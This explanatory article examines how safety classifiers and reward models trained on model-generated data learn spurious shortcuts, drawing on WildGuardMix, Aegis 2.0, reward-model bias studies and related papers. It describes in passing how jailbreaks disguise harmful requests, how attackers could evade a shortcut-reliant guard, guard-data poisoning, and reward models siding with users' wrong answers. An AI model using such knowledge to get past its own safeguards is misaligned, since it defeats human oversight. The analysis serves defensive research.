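# Spurious correlations in safety classifiers trained on model-generated data

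## Safety classifiers, generated training data and spurious correlations

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or another model's internal state as harmful or safe. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) run these classifiers alongside them, for example to reject a request for help with a chemical weapon or to cut off an answer before a dangerous detail reaches the user. Many of these classifiers learn from generated data, which are training examples whose text, label or both came from a model. Generated data are quick to make and easy to aim at a particular kind of harm. But the way developers generate them can make the label correlate with something unrelated to harm, such as a stock phrase or the typical style of the model that wrote the text. A classifier that relies on such a spurious correlation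 can pass its developer's tests and still fail in use.

### Where the classifier sits

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to protect Claude, Anthropic's language model, from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The input classifier labels the user's prompt. At each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Both classifiers are language models that the team trained further on labelled examples. Practitioners also call such a classifier a guard.

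An output classifier that never receives the prompt can miss a harmful answer whose meaning depends on that prompt. Attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the answer looked innocent on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

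A classifier can also work from inside the guarded model. As an LLM processes a text it computes long lists of numbers for each token, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on these. In the simplest case the probe computes

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe costs next to nothing. In the 2026 system a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a separate guard decide jointly. Developers can fit probes, input classifiers and exchange classifiers to the same labelled examples, so a fault in the examples can reach all of them.

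### Why developers generate the examples

Real harmful requests are scarce. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) assumes that such requests make up a negligible fraction of production traffic, and a developer would need a long time to collect enough genuine questions about bioweapons. A good collection of harmful answers is also a hazard in itself, and labelling it by hand requires subject experts. When the policy changes, the labels become outdated.

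Anthropic uses a written constitution, which lists in ordinary language the content to restrict and the content to permit. In Sharma and colleagues' constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless content includes explaining school chemistry.

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes queries that span the categories of the constitution.
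2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those queries.
3. Another model, working from a prompt, filters out refusals that slipped in by accident.
4. Automatic transformations multiply the examples: translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak templates.
5. A language model invents further attacks, and the developers add pools of ordinary harmless text.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the resulting dataset, with about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts, so nobody had to collect real attacks. The transformations put some prompts into ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates. The method works up to a point. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, a system guarded by classifiers trained this way refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak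 attempts.

When the policy changes, the developer edits the constitution and runs the pipeline again. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for the biology classifier of its model Claude Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company revised the constitution, asked experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier.

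Each step, though, can leave traces in one class of examples that are missing from the other. Sharma and colleagues found that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or wander off topic, and that such responses can make the classifier worse, although they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments. Other datasets differ between classes by design. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that developers often have a safety-trained model write the safe responses and an unaligned one write the harmful responses, so refusal phrases appear almost only under the safe label. An example's source (its dataset, generating model or prompt template) then predicts its label without any need to consider what the text means.

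### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and hidden conditions

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and may not hold when the classifier is used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to any feature outside the set relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a perfect one can be spurious. Which features are relevant depends on the task. Water in the background is irrelevant if the aim is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but it is relevant if the aim is to classify habitats, and the bird's anatomy is then the spurious cue.

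The survey separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others arise in sampling, as when one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the rest. Safety data have both. Dangerous biology questions name pathogens more often than small talk does, both in reality and in datasets, but naming a pathogen is not harmful. Correlations between the form of a sentence and its label are closer to the second kind. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) looked at the training data of WildGuard, a guard model trained on a large generated dataset, and found that safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. The five items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can".

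A classifier may or may not learn to use a correlation in its training data. If it learns a decision rule that relies on the correlation, that rule is a shortcut. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on those examples too, but fail when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in all these cases. The paper gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the objects by location, so it could only guess when they appeared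 in new places. Tests that kept the original layout could not have revealed this problem.

The same article describes a more serious case. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could score reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. The hospital was a hidden condition, which is an unrecorded or unnoticed feature of the data, or of how people made them, that the classifier comes to depend on. In generated text, the hidden condition may be the model that wrote an example or the template that prompted it. A developer who discards this information when merging files cannot easily check later whether the classifier depends on it.

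Training can settle on such a rule even when the intended one is available, because the usual objective rewards correct labels on the training set regardless of how the classifier arrives at them. The 2024 survey adds that a shortcut is often simpler to learn, and that it can be the better predictor on the training data if the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one. For example, a classifier can detect a question mark more reliably than it can infer harm from the text of a dual-use biology question.

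### A marker that agrees with the label 95% of the time

Suppose a training set has 10,000 texts, half harmful and half harmless. Some contain an artefact, such as a phrase that the generating model tends to use when it writes harmful requests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives each example i a class label tᵢ and a second label qᵢ, which is 1 if the artefact is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the two labels agree in 95% of each class.

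| | Marker present | Marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,750 | 250 |
| Harmless | 250 | 4,750 |

A classifier that has learned only "marker means harmful" would score about 95% on a random fifth of the data set aside for testing, because the proportions there are the same. On a balanced set of texts in which the marker is independent of harm, it would score 50%, whether the marker is common or rare. It would score 0% on the 500 examples where marker and label disagree.

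Of those 500 examples, the 250 harmless texts with the marker are false positives, which the classifier wrongly flags, and the 250 harmful texts without it are false negatives, which the classifier misses. Average accuracy hides these errors because the other 9,500 cases are easy. Worst-group accuracy reveals them because it is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by crossing the label with the suspected feature, which here are the four cells of the table. For the marker rule, worst-group accuracy is zero.

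Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in training, but only 60.0% in testing, where its average was 97.3%. The network had in effect memorised the exceptions, so high training accuracy on every group does not show that a network will do well on every group in testing. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and grouped by mentions of social identities, is closer to safety work. For standard training on this dataset, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports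 92.1% accuracy on average and 55.6% on the worst group. It also reports 74.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, fifteen points above Sagawa and colleagues' figure, although the two averages differ by less than one point. Worst-group accuracy is evidently much more sensitive than average accuracy to the details of training, so a single worst-group figure deserves some caution.

Another common measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the marker rule scores marked texts 1 and unmarked texts 0, a harmful text scores higher with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and ties with probability 0.095, so the AUC is 0.95. Among marked texts alone, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. AUC therefore hides the shortcut just as average accuracy does, unless someone computes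 it on the right subset of the data.

AUC has another weakness for deployed classifiers. Suppose 1% of harmless texts score higher than every harmful text, and the other 99% score lower. The AUC is 0.99, yet the classifier catches no harmful texts at any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use a variant on a logarithmic scale, which concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

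Random label noise can produce the same 95%. If there were no marker and careless labelling had flipped 5% of the labels at random, a classifier that judged every text correctly would score 95% on a random test split, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. It would score 100% once the labels were corrected. Random errors don't follow any feature, and they tend to average out with enough data. But more data from the same source would leave the marker exactly as predictive as before, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities persist in very large datasets. Labelling errors become dangerous in the same way as the marker when they follow a feature irrelevant to harm. Such a label artefact can enter through an LLM judge (a language model prompted to label or compare texts) or a reward model (a model trained on preference judgements to score responses).

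Spurious correlation also differs from ordinary distribution shift. Write a for an attribute of the text and y for its label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) splits their joint distribution into p(a), how common each value of the attribute is, and p(y|a), how the label depends on it. A guard trained on English prompts that then serves Thai speakers faces a change in p(a), because its training data had no Thai prompts. A spurious correlation involves p(y|a). In the example, the probability that a marked text is harmful falls from 0.95 in training to 0.5 in use, although marked texts were plentiful in training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square combines a colour and a shape that the model has seen only separately. The two changes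 often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy on new data.

Few real classifiers are as simple as the marker rule. In experiments that included skin-cancer images, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found that models also learned the robust features but used the spurious ones whenever the test samples contained them, even when the training data was only weakly biased. A safety classifier may therefore have learned features that indicate harm and still change its verdict when the marker appears. Developers can test for this with controlled edits, which change one feature of a text in a way that leaves its correct label known. The flip rate is the share of examples whose verdict changes after the edit. For the pure marker rule, adding or deleting the marker gives a flip rate of 100%. The other main check is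 a held-out-source test, which evaluates the classifier on examples from a source that contributed no training data.

### What each error costs

A missed request matters most when an attacker can repeat the miss. Sharma and colleagues worry chiefly about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a domain, because someone without expertise needs reliable answers to many questions in a row to build a weapon. If a guard missed each of ten necessary questions independently with probability 5%, all ten would get through about once in ten trillion tries. The real protection is weaker because attackers can rephrase and retry. But a guard that misses every text without the marker offers almost no protection, since an attacker can leave the marker out of all ten questions. If the marker is a habit of the generating model that human users do not share, attackers will leave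 it out without trying. In that case, if one request in a thousand were harmful, the guard would miss every harmful request and still be 99.9% accurate.

False positives affect people with legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version with a chemical-weapons constitution raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The same method with a broader constitution refused roughly 1.74%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' 2026 system flagged 0.05%. The constitutions and traffic differed, so these rates are better evidence of improvement than of its size.

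An average over all traffic also hides which users are affected most. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, at the model's launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. The August revision cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier for the same model's cybersecurity safeguards flags benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Neither case is evidence of a shortcut. Anthropic made the biology restrictions broad on purpose, and dangerous biology requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones. Its classifiers flagged a draft grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, for example, and Leong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*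 that vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens.

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful texts through, and lowering it does the opposite. Sharma and colleagues set limits on the false-positive rate, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A shortcut limits what developers can achieve by moving the threshold. Because the marker rule gives a harmless text with the marker a higher score than a harmful text without it, no threshold can let the first through and stop the second.

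## How generating the examples ties source and wording to the label

When a developer asks a model to write a harmful request and labels the result "harmful", the same instruction produces both the text and its label. Other features that result from the instruction, such as a typical sentence form or the model's writing habits, then appear with that label too. The papers on two public datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, describe their methods in enough detail to show where this happens.

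### Separate instructions for harmful and harmless prompts

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained their guard on 86,759 items from WildGuardMix: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, using a different template for each class. For the harmful class, the team listed narrow topics such as body shaming and told GPT-4 to write specific, realistic requests that a language model should refuse. For the harmless class, they asked for requests that look harmful but are not, and gave the example of asking how to smash a ball in tennis.

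The paper prints eight of the resulting harmless prompts, and all eight are questions. The templates are therefore a likely cause of the pattern that Tasawong and colleagues found in this dataset, where safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful prompts tend to be commands. Nobody has confirmed this by regenerating the harmless prompts with a command as the example.

One later step works against such ties. The team rewrote many direct requests from both classes as jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics per prompt from a pool collected from real conversations. The prompts without a response include 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless ones in this style, so the style itself barely helps predict the label.

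The direct prompts are less balanced. Of those GPT-4 wrote without a response, 10,451 are harmful and 3,086 are harmless, so 77% are harmful. Most of the other harmless direct prompts come from older collections by human annotators, which contribute 7,361 harmless and 2,130 harmful prompts, or 78% harmless. A direct request in GPT-4's phrasing is therefore more likely to be labelled harmful than one in an annotator's phrasing. Counting the labels would not reveal this pattern, because the two classes are similar in total size.

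No experiment shows that WildGuard relies on this difference, but one result makes it worth checking. The training data include 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the items. When Rao and colleagues left these out, WildGuard lost 10.3 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) on ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts. This could have happened because the classifier tied its verdicts to generated wording, or because the generated prompts left out some of the things real users ask for.

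### Refusals on one side, compliance on the other

To generate the responses, the team sent each prompt to eight models with an added sentence telling the model to comply or refuse. It then selected 17,821 prompts with one refusal and one compliant answer each. Harmless prompts also have refusals, so a refusal in this part of the data does not indicate whether the prompt was harmful, but it does determine the response's label, because a refusal counts as harmless whatever the prompt was. In their audit, Feng and colleagues found no response to a harmful prompt labeled both "refusal" and "harmful".

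Filtering can tighten this link. GPT-4 labelled the responses from the eight models, and the team recategorised those that did not match the intended label. Under the prompt that the paper gives for GPT-4's classifications, GPT-4 judges harmfulness only for responses that do not refuse. If the filter used that prompt, which the paper does not state outright, no response could have been labelled both a refusal and harmful. Annotators who checked 500 items agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for harmful responses.

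Recategorising also affects which models' responses end up in each class. If a cautious model refuses a harmful prompt despite an instruction to comply, its response moves to the refusals. Only models that comply can supply harmful responses, so the least restricted ones may dominate that class even though all eight received the same instructions. The paper does not break the responses down by model, so the size of this effect in WildGuardMix is unknown.

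In one small part of the dataset, different models wrote the harmful and harmless responses by design. An early version of the classifier had misjudged nuanced answers, many of which complied but added a warning, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them. Some of the new examples use prompts that make several requests at once. For these, GPT-4 wrote refusals of harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmless prompts. It refused too often when asked to write compliant answers to harmful prompts, so the other models wrote those. Within this subset, a reader who recognised GPT-4's style would know that the response was harmless. The subset is only part of the 2,334 pairs added to cover nuanced answers, out of 37,976 pairs in total. For most of the other responses, the same eight models received both instructions, so the writer is a much weaker clue to the label.

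### A second writer in Aegis 2.0

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B-v0.1 to generate responses to existing prompts, including known jailbreaks. This model has little safety training and complied with many harmful requests, so the data contained few of the refusals that current chat models often produce. The team therefore prompted another model, Gemma-2-27B, to refuse harmful requests in varied ways. Some of its responses refuse directly, while others explain the possible consequences, offer a different kind of help or redirect the conversation.

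Gemma wrote 5,200 of the 17,368 responses, or 30%. Its responses were meant to be safe, while Mistral's may be safe or harmful, so Gemma's style is strong evidence for the safe label. A classifier could label 30% of the responses by recognising that style, but it would need another rule for the rest. The link between source and label is therefore weaker than in a dataset where a different model wrote each class. It is also easy to overlook, because the paper's limitations section names Mistral as the only model that wrote responses.

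The labelling adds another link between source and class. Twelve annotators labelled whole conversations. When they judged a conversation unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the response itself was harmful. One of the three was a version of Gemma-2-27B, so the same model may have both written a refusal and helped decide its label.

### Why the training data cannot separate harm from source

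Take the extreme case, in which model A wrote every harmful example and model B wrote every safe one. Let yᵢ be 1 if example i has the label "harmful" and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 1 if A wrote it and 0 if B did. Then sᵢ = yᵢ for every example, and "harmful" and "written by A" are the same variable in the data. Training looks for a classifier h with a low average loss

L(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

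where xᵢ is the text of example i, n is the number of examples and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. Let f be a classifier that recognises harm perfectly and g one that recognises A's writing perfectly. They give the same output on every xᵢ, so L(f) = L(g) for any choice of ℓ.

Giving some examples more weight changes nothing, because f and g agree on every example. As with the marker, a random validation split or more data from the same models would not help. Worst-group accuracy, which exposed the marker rule, also fails here because the groups that would expose g, harmful texts by B and safe texts by A, are both empty.

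Other rules fit the data equally well:

| Rule for flagging a text | Accuracy in training | Harmful text unlike A's | Harmless text like A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is harmful | 100% | Flagged | Passed |
| A wrote it | 100% | Passed | Flagged |
| It is harmful and A wrote it | 100% | Passed | Passed |
| It is harmful or A wrote it | 100% | Flagged | Flagged |

A classifier that had learned the third rule would correctly pass a harmless text in A's style, so a developer who tested only for false positives would find nothing wrong. The classifier would still miss harmful requests from anyone who did not write like A.

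When some labels are wrong, the training loss may favour the wrong rule. Suppose a developer asks model A for 5,000 harmful texts and labels them all "harmful", but 250 are harmless, for instance because A refused. Model B writes 5,000 safe texts, which are labelled "safe". The rule "A wrote it" scores 100% on the training labels, while a perfect judge of harm scores 97.5%. If the developer removes the 250 mislabelled texts, both rules score 100%.

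These examples and labels can't determine which rule the classifier learns, but data from other sources or the classifier's prior knowledge could. A guard starts out as a language model already trained on a lot of text about weapons, fraud and abuse, so it may learn the intended rule without much help. But training also tends to favour the simpler feature, which Tasawong and colleagues call simplicity bias, so the rule it learns depends heavily on how easily it can detect the source.

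### How easily a classifier can recognise the generator

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well a classifier can tell which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two candidate models, as in a two-class dataset with a different writer for each class, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

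To find out where this information sits, the team altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Same, with words in random order | 88.9% |
| Same, with letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
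| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice. ChatGPT often uses "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often opens with "based on the text". But the classifier can still identify the source model after a third model has paraphrased or even translated the text, so the models must also differ in what they mention and how much detail they give. Because the team retrained the classifier each time, these figures measure how much information survives, not how well a classifier trained on the originals would perform on paraphrased text.

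A classifier can also learn to identify the source from simple features and few examples. A linear model that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs identified which of the five chat models wrote a text with 85.5% accuracy. In a similar test with four smaller models, a classifier trained on ten samples reached 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. When three annotators judged each response in WildGuardMix's test set, their agreement on harm had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement suggests that harm is a noisier target than source, although people and classifiers may find different things difficult.

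Identifying a text's source is harder when the candidates are closely related. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. When one model used different sampling methods, which control how randomly it picks the next word, accuracy was at most 59.6% for any pair of methods, compared with 50% for guessing. Varying only the sampling method between two classes written by the same model therefore adds little that a classifier could use as a proxy for the label.

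Switching to a different model may help less than expected, because a model trained on another model's output picks up its style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. To know whether two generators are really different sources, a developer would have to find out what each was trained on.

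The team also trained the classifier on all but one of the models and then gave it the missing model's responses. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. A safety classifier that relied on source might likewise treat text from an unfamiliar model as if it came from the training generator it resembles. No such test included human writers, so it is unknown how a classifier that relied on source would treat a human attacker.

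The models all answered the same ordinary prompts. The results show that a classifier can easily detect the source of a response. The experiment did not test whether a guard uses the source when it also has evidence of harm.

### When one model writes every class

If generated data were harmful in themselves, a classifier trained on them should get worse even when the same model writes the examples for every class. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this outside safety, on natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A well-known shortcut is to answer "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It fails on pairs such as "The teacher thanked the student" and "The student thanked the teacher".

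The researchers trained one copy of Llama-2-7B as a classifier on MultiNLI, a general dataset for the task, and another copy to generate similar examples. They prepared six versions of the classifier, with between 0 and 391,722 real training examples, to see whether its starting point mattered. They then trained each version further on up to 73,080 examples, either generated or real. They tested the resulting classifiers on MultiNLI and on HANS, a dataset that exposes the word-overlap shortcut and two related ones. They expected generated examples to raise accuracy on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS.

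Only the classifier that started with 20,000 real examples followed this pattern. The one trained on the most real examples also lost accuracy on HANS, but its accuracy fluctuated too much for a firm conclusion. In most settings, real examples improved accuracy on HANS more than generated ones did, or reduced it less. The gap was smaller than the researchers expected, and on the general test the generated examples were nearly as useful as real ones.

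This may be because the generator made pairs with complete word overlap more common but barely strengthened the link between overlap and the label, which is what makes a shortcut useful to a classifier. By their counts, these pairs made up 0.6% of the real examples and 1.5% of the generated ones, while the share of them labeled "entails" rose only from 89.9% to 91.7%.

The team also built a set with a perfect link between word overlap and the "entails" label. From the generated examples, they selected only "entails" pairs with complete overlap and, for the other two labels, only pairs without it. Classifiers trained on this set fell towards zero accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading. The situation is the same as with models A and B, except that the easy feature the classifiers relied on was word overlap instead of the writer.

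These results are evidence against any general claim that models trained on generated data learn shortcuts. They are less informative about safety datasets in which each class has a different writer, because here one generator wrote all three classes from a template in which only the label name changed. Zhang and Pavlick also caution that they studied one kind of bias, and that others may emerge in generated data in very different ways.

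An attacker can also plant a hidden condition deliberately. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of a guard's training data and reversed many of its verdicts, in some cases nearly all those they targeted.

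## How reward models and LLM judges pass their biases into the labels

When one model writes the examples for every class, a classifier can't use differences between writers to predict the label. But the developer still needs labels, and often gets them from another model. GPT-4 labelled the responses in WildGuardMix, and three language models helped to label Aegis 2.0. Reward models and LLM judges both respond to features unrelated to harm, such as the length of an answer or an apology at the start. If such a feature affects which label a text receives, or whether the text enters the dataset, a classifier can learn the feature along with harm.

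### How a reward model learns to score a response

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers mainly use it to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model until its responses earn higher scores. To train the reward model itself, they collect prompts with two responses each and record which response a person, or another model, preferred. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the usual loss for one such pair:

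ℓ = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y⁺. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The training loss contains no term for quality, so training raises the score for any feature that is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model that scores every response the same has an average loss of 0.693. One that scores only by length, giving the longer answer 0.4 points more, has an average loss of 0.673. These pairs don't show whether people liked the length or the content, though longer answers may well have won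 because they contained more. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list agreement with the user's views and certain keywords as other features that reward models rely on, and propose a training method that filters such features out.

A reward model can use the identity of the model that wrote a response as a shortcut, just as it can use length. Preference datasets draw on a limited set of models, some of which write better answers than others, so a reward model can lower its loss by recognising the better ones. Two studies outside safety measured how well a predictor can do with generator identity alone. *IsoVRBench* (2026) predicted which of two generated videos people preferred using only the generators' names, with 74.1% to 78.2% accuracy depending on the benchmark. This was more accurate on every benchmark than VideoReward,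 a trained reward model that had access to the videos. For written descriptions of emotions, *Style over Substance* (2026) reports a score of 65.5 for a predictor that used only the generators' identities, compared with 66.5 for a judge fine-tuned on the text and 56.1 for a predictor that used only length. A simple word-frequency classifier identified the source system from the text with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

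A reward model that learns to recognise who wrote a response can also end up preferring the worse one. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a person wrote the preferred caption in each training pair and a model wrote the rejected one. The resulting reward model scored 0.360, below chance, on a benchmark where models had written both responses. It had learned to tell human writing from model writing, and among model-written responses the more human-looking one was usually worse.

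### What tests of reward models have found

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which features of a response pair a reward model generalises from and which pairs it has to memorise. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, separately on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, leaving each pair out of five subsets. For each pair, they compared the probability of a correct prediction when the pair was in the training data with the probability when it was not. A large difference means the model got the pair right mostly by memorising it. They used two human preference datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 models, and the part of Community Alignment they used has about 137,000 pairs, with responses from one model.

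In PRISM, the two strongest predictors of a reward model's accuracy were which model wrote each response and how strongly the user preferred one response. The reward models gave consistently higher scores to responses from some models, usually ones that people also liked. When a user preferred another response to one from a favoured model, the reward models were fairly accurate if they had seen the pair in training and much less accurate if they had not. They seem to have learned that the favoured model usually wins and memorised the exceptions, much as the Waterbirds network did.

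Community Alignment has only one writer, but it had a different hidden condition. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their topics or their English. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues think the models had picked up on the recruitment wave.

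They also found that the reward models easily predicted when people would prefer an answer that complied with the request, but mostly had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred a refusal. A reward model like this could score good refusals too low when it is used on answers to dangerous prompts. Much of the models' memorisation also went to pairs with an obvious winner, because pushing two scores further apart keeps lowering the loss even when their order is already right. That leaves less for close calls, where safety labels are hardest to get right.

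Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations and do not show what happens inside the models. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. They did not test the much larger models that many developers use, or reward models trained on preferences from other models.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested five existing reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. It tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, where an answer's correctness doesn't depend on its length. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a longer version of the correct answer, at about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often. The oldest of the five, based on a model called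 DeBERTa, preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one much more often than it preferred the short correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models did the reverse and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. Anyone who assumes that reward models favour long answers may therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

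Tone also affected the reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test whether the models favored answers that agreed with the user, the team kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, and counted how often the model then scored the wrong answer highest.

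| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Average correlation with a model's style |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 0.10 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 0.09 |

The last column comes from a test of familiar style. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was according to each of ten language models. A response that is unusually probable under Llama, compared with the other nine, reads like Llama's own writing. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average correlations are weak, around 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. Every reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of individual language models, but these still account for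 only 4% to 16% of the variation.

Reward models can also judge responses by their content when surface features don't separate the better response from the worse one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) built pairs in which the two responses used similar wording, then had another model paraphrase every response. The reward models' preferences persisted after the paraphrasing.

### Three routes into the training data

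A reward model can affect a safety dataset by labelling texts, by selecting them, or by shaping the model that writes them.

To label the data, the developer scores each response with a reward model and calls it safe if the score exceeds a threshold. But training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value of a reward has no meaning as a probability. Suppose the safe and harmful answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and those to another prompt score −1 and −3. The reward model has ranked both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0 labels both answers to the first prompt safe and both answers to the second harmful. A classifier trained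 on these labels would learn to predict the label from the prompt's topic.

If an apology adds b points to the score, it changes the label of a harmful text only when that text would otherwise have scored less than b points below the threshold, so the errors are concentrated among borderline texts. An LLM judge outputs a label directly, without a reward threshold, but an apology can change its label on a borderline text in the same way.

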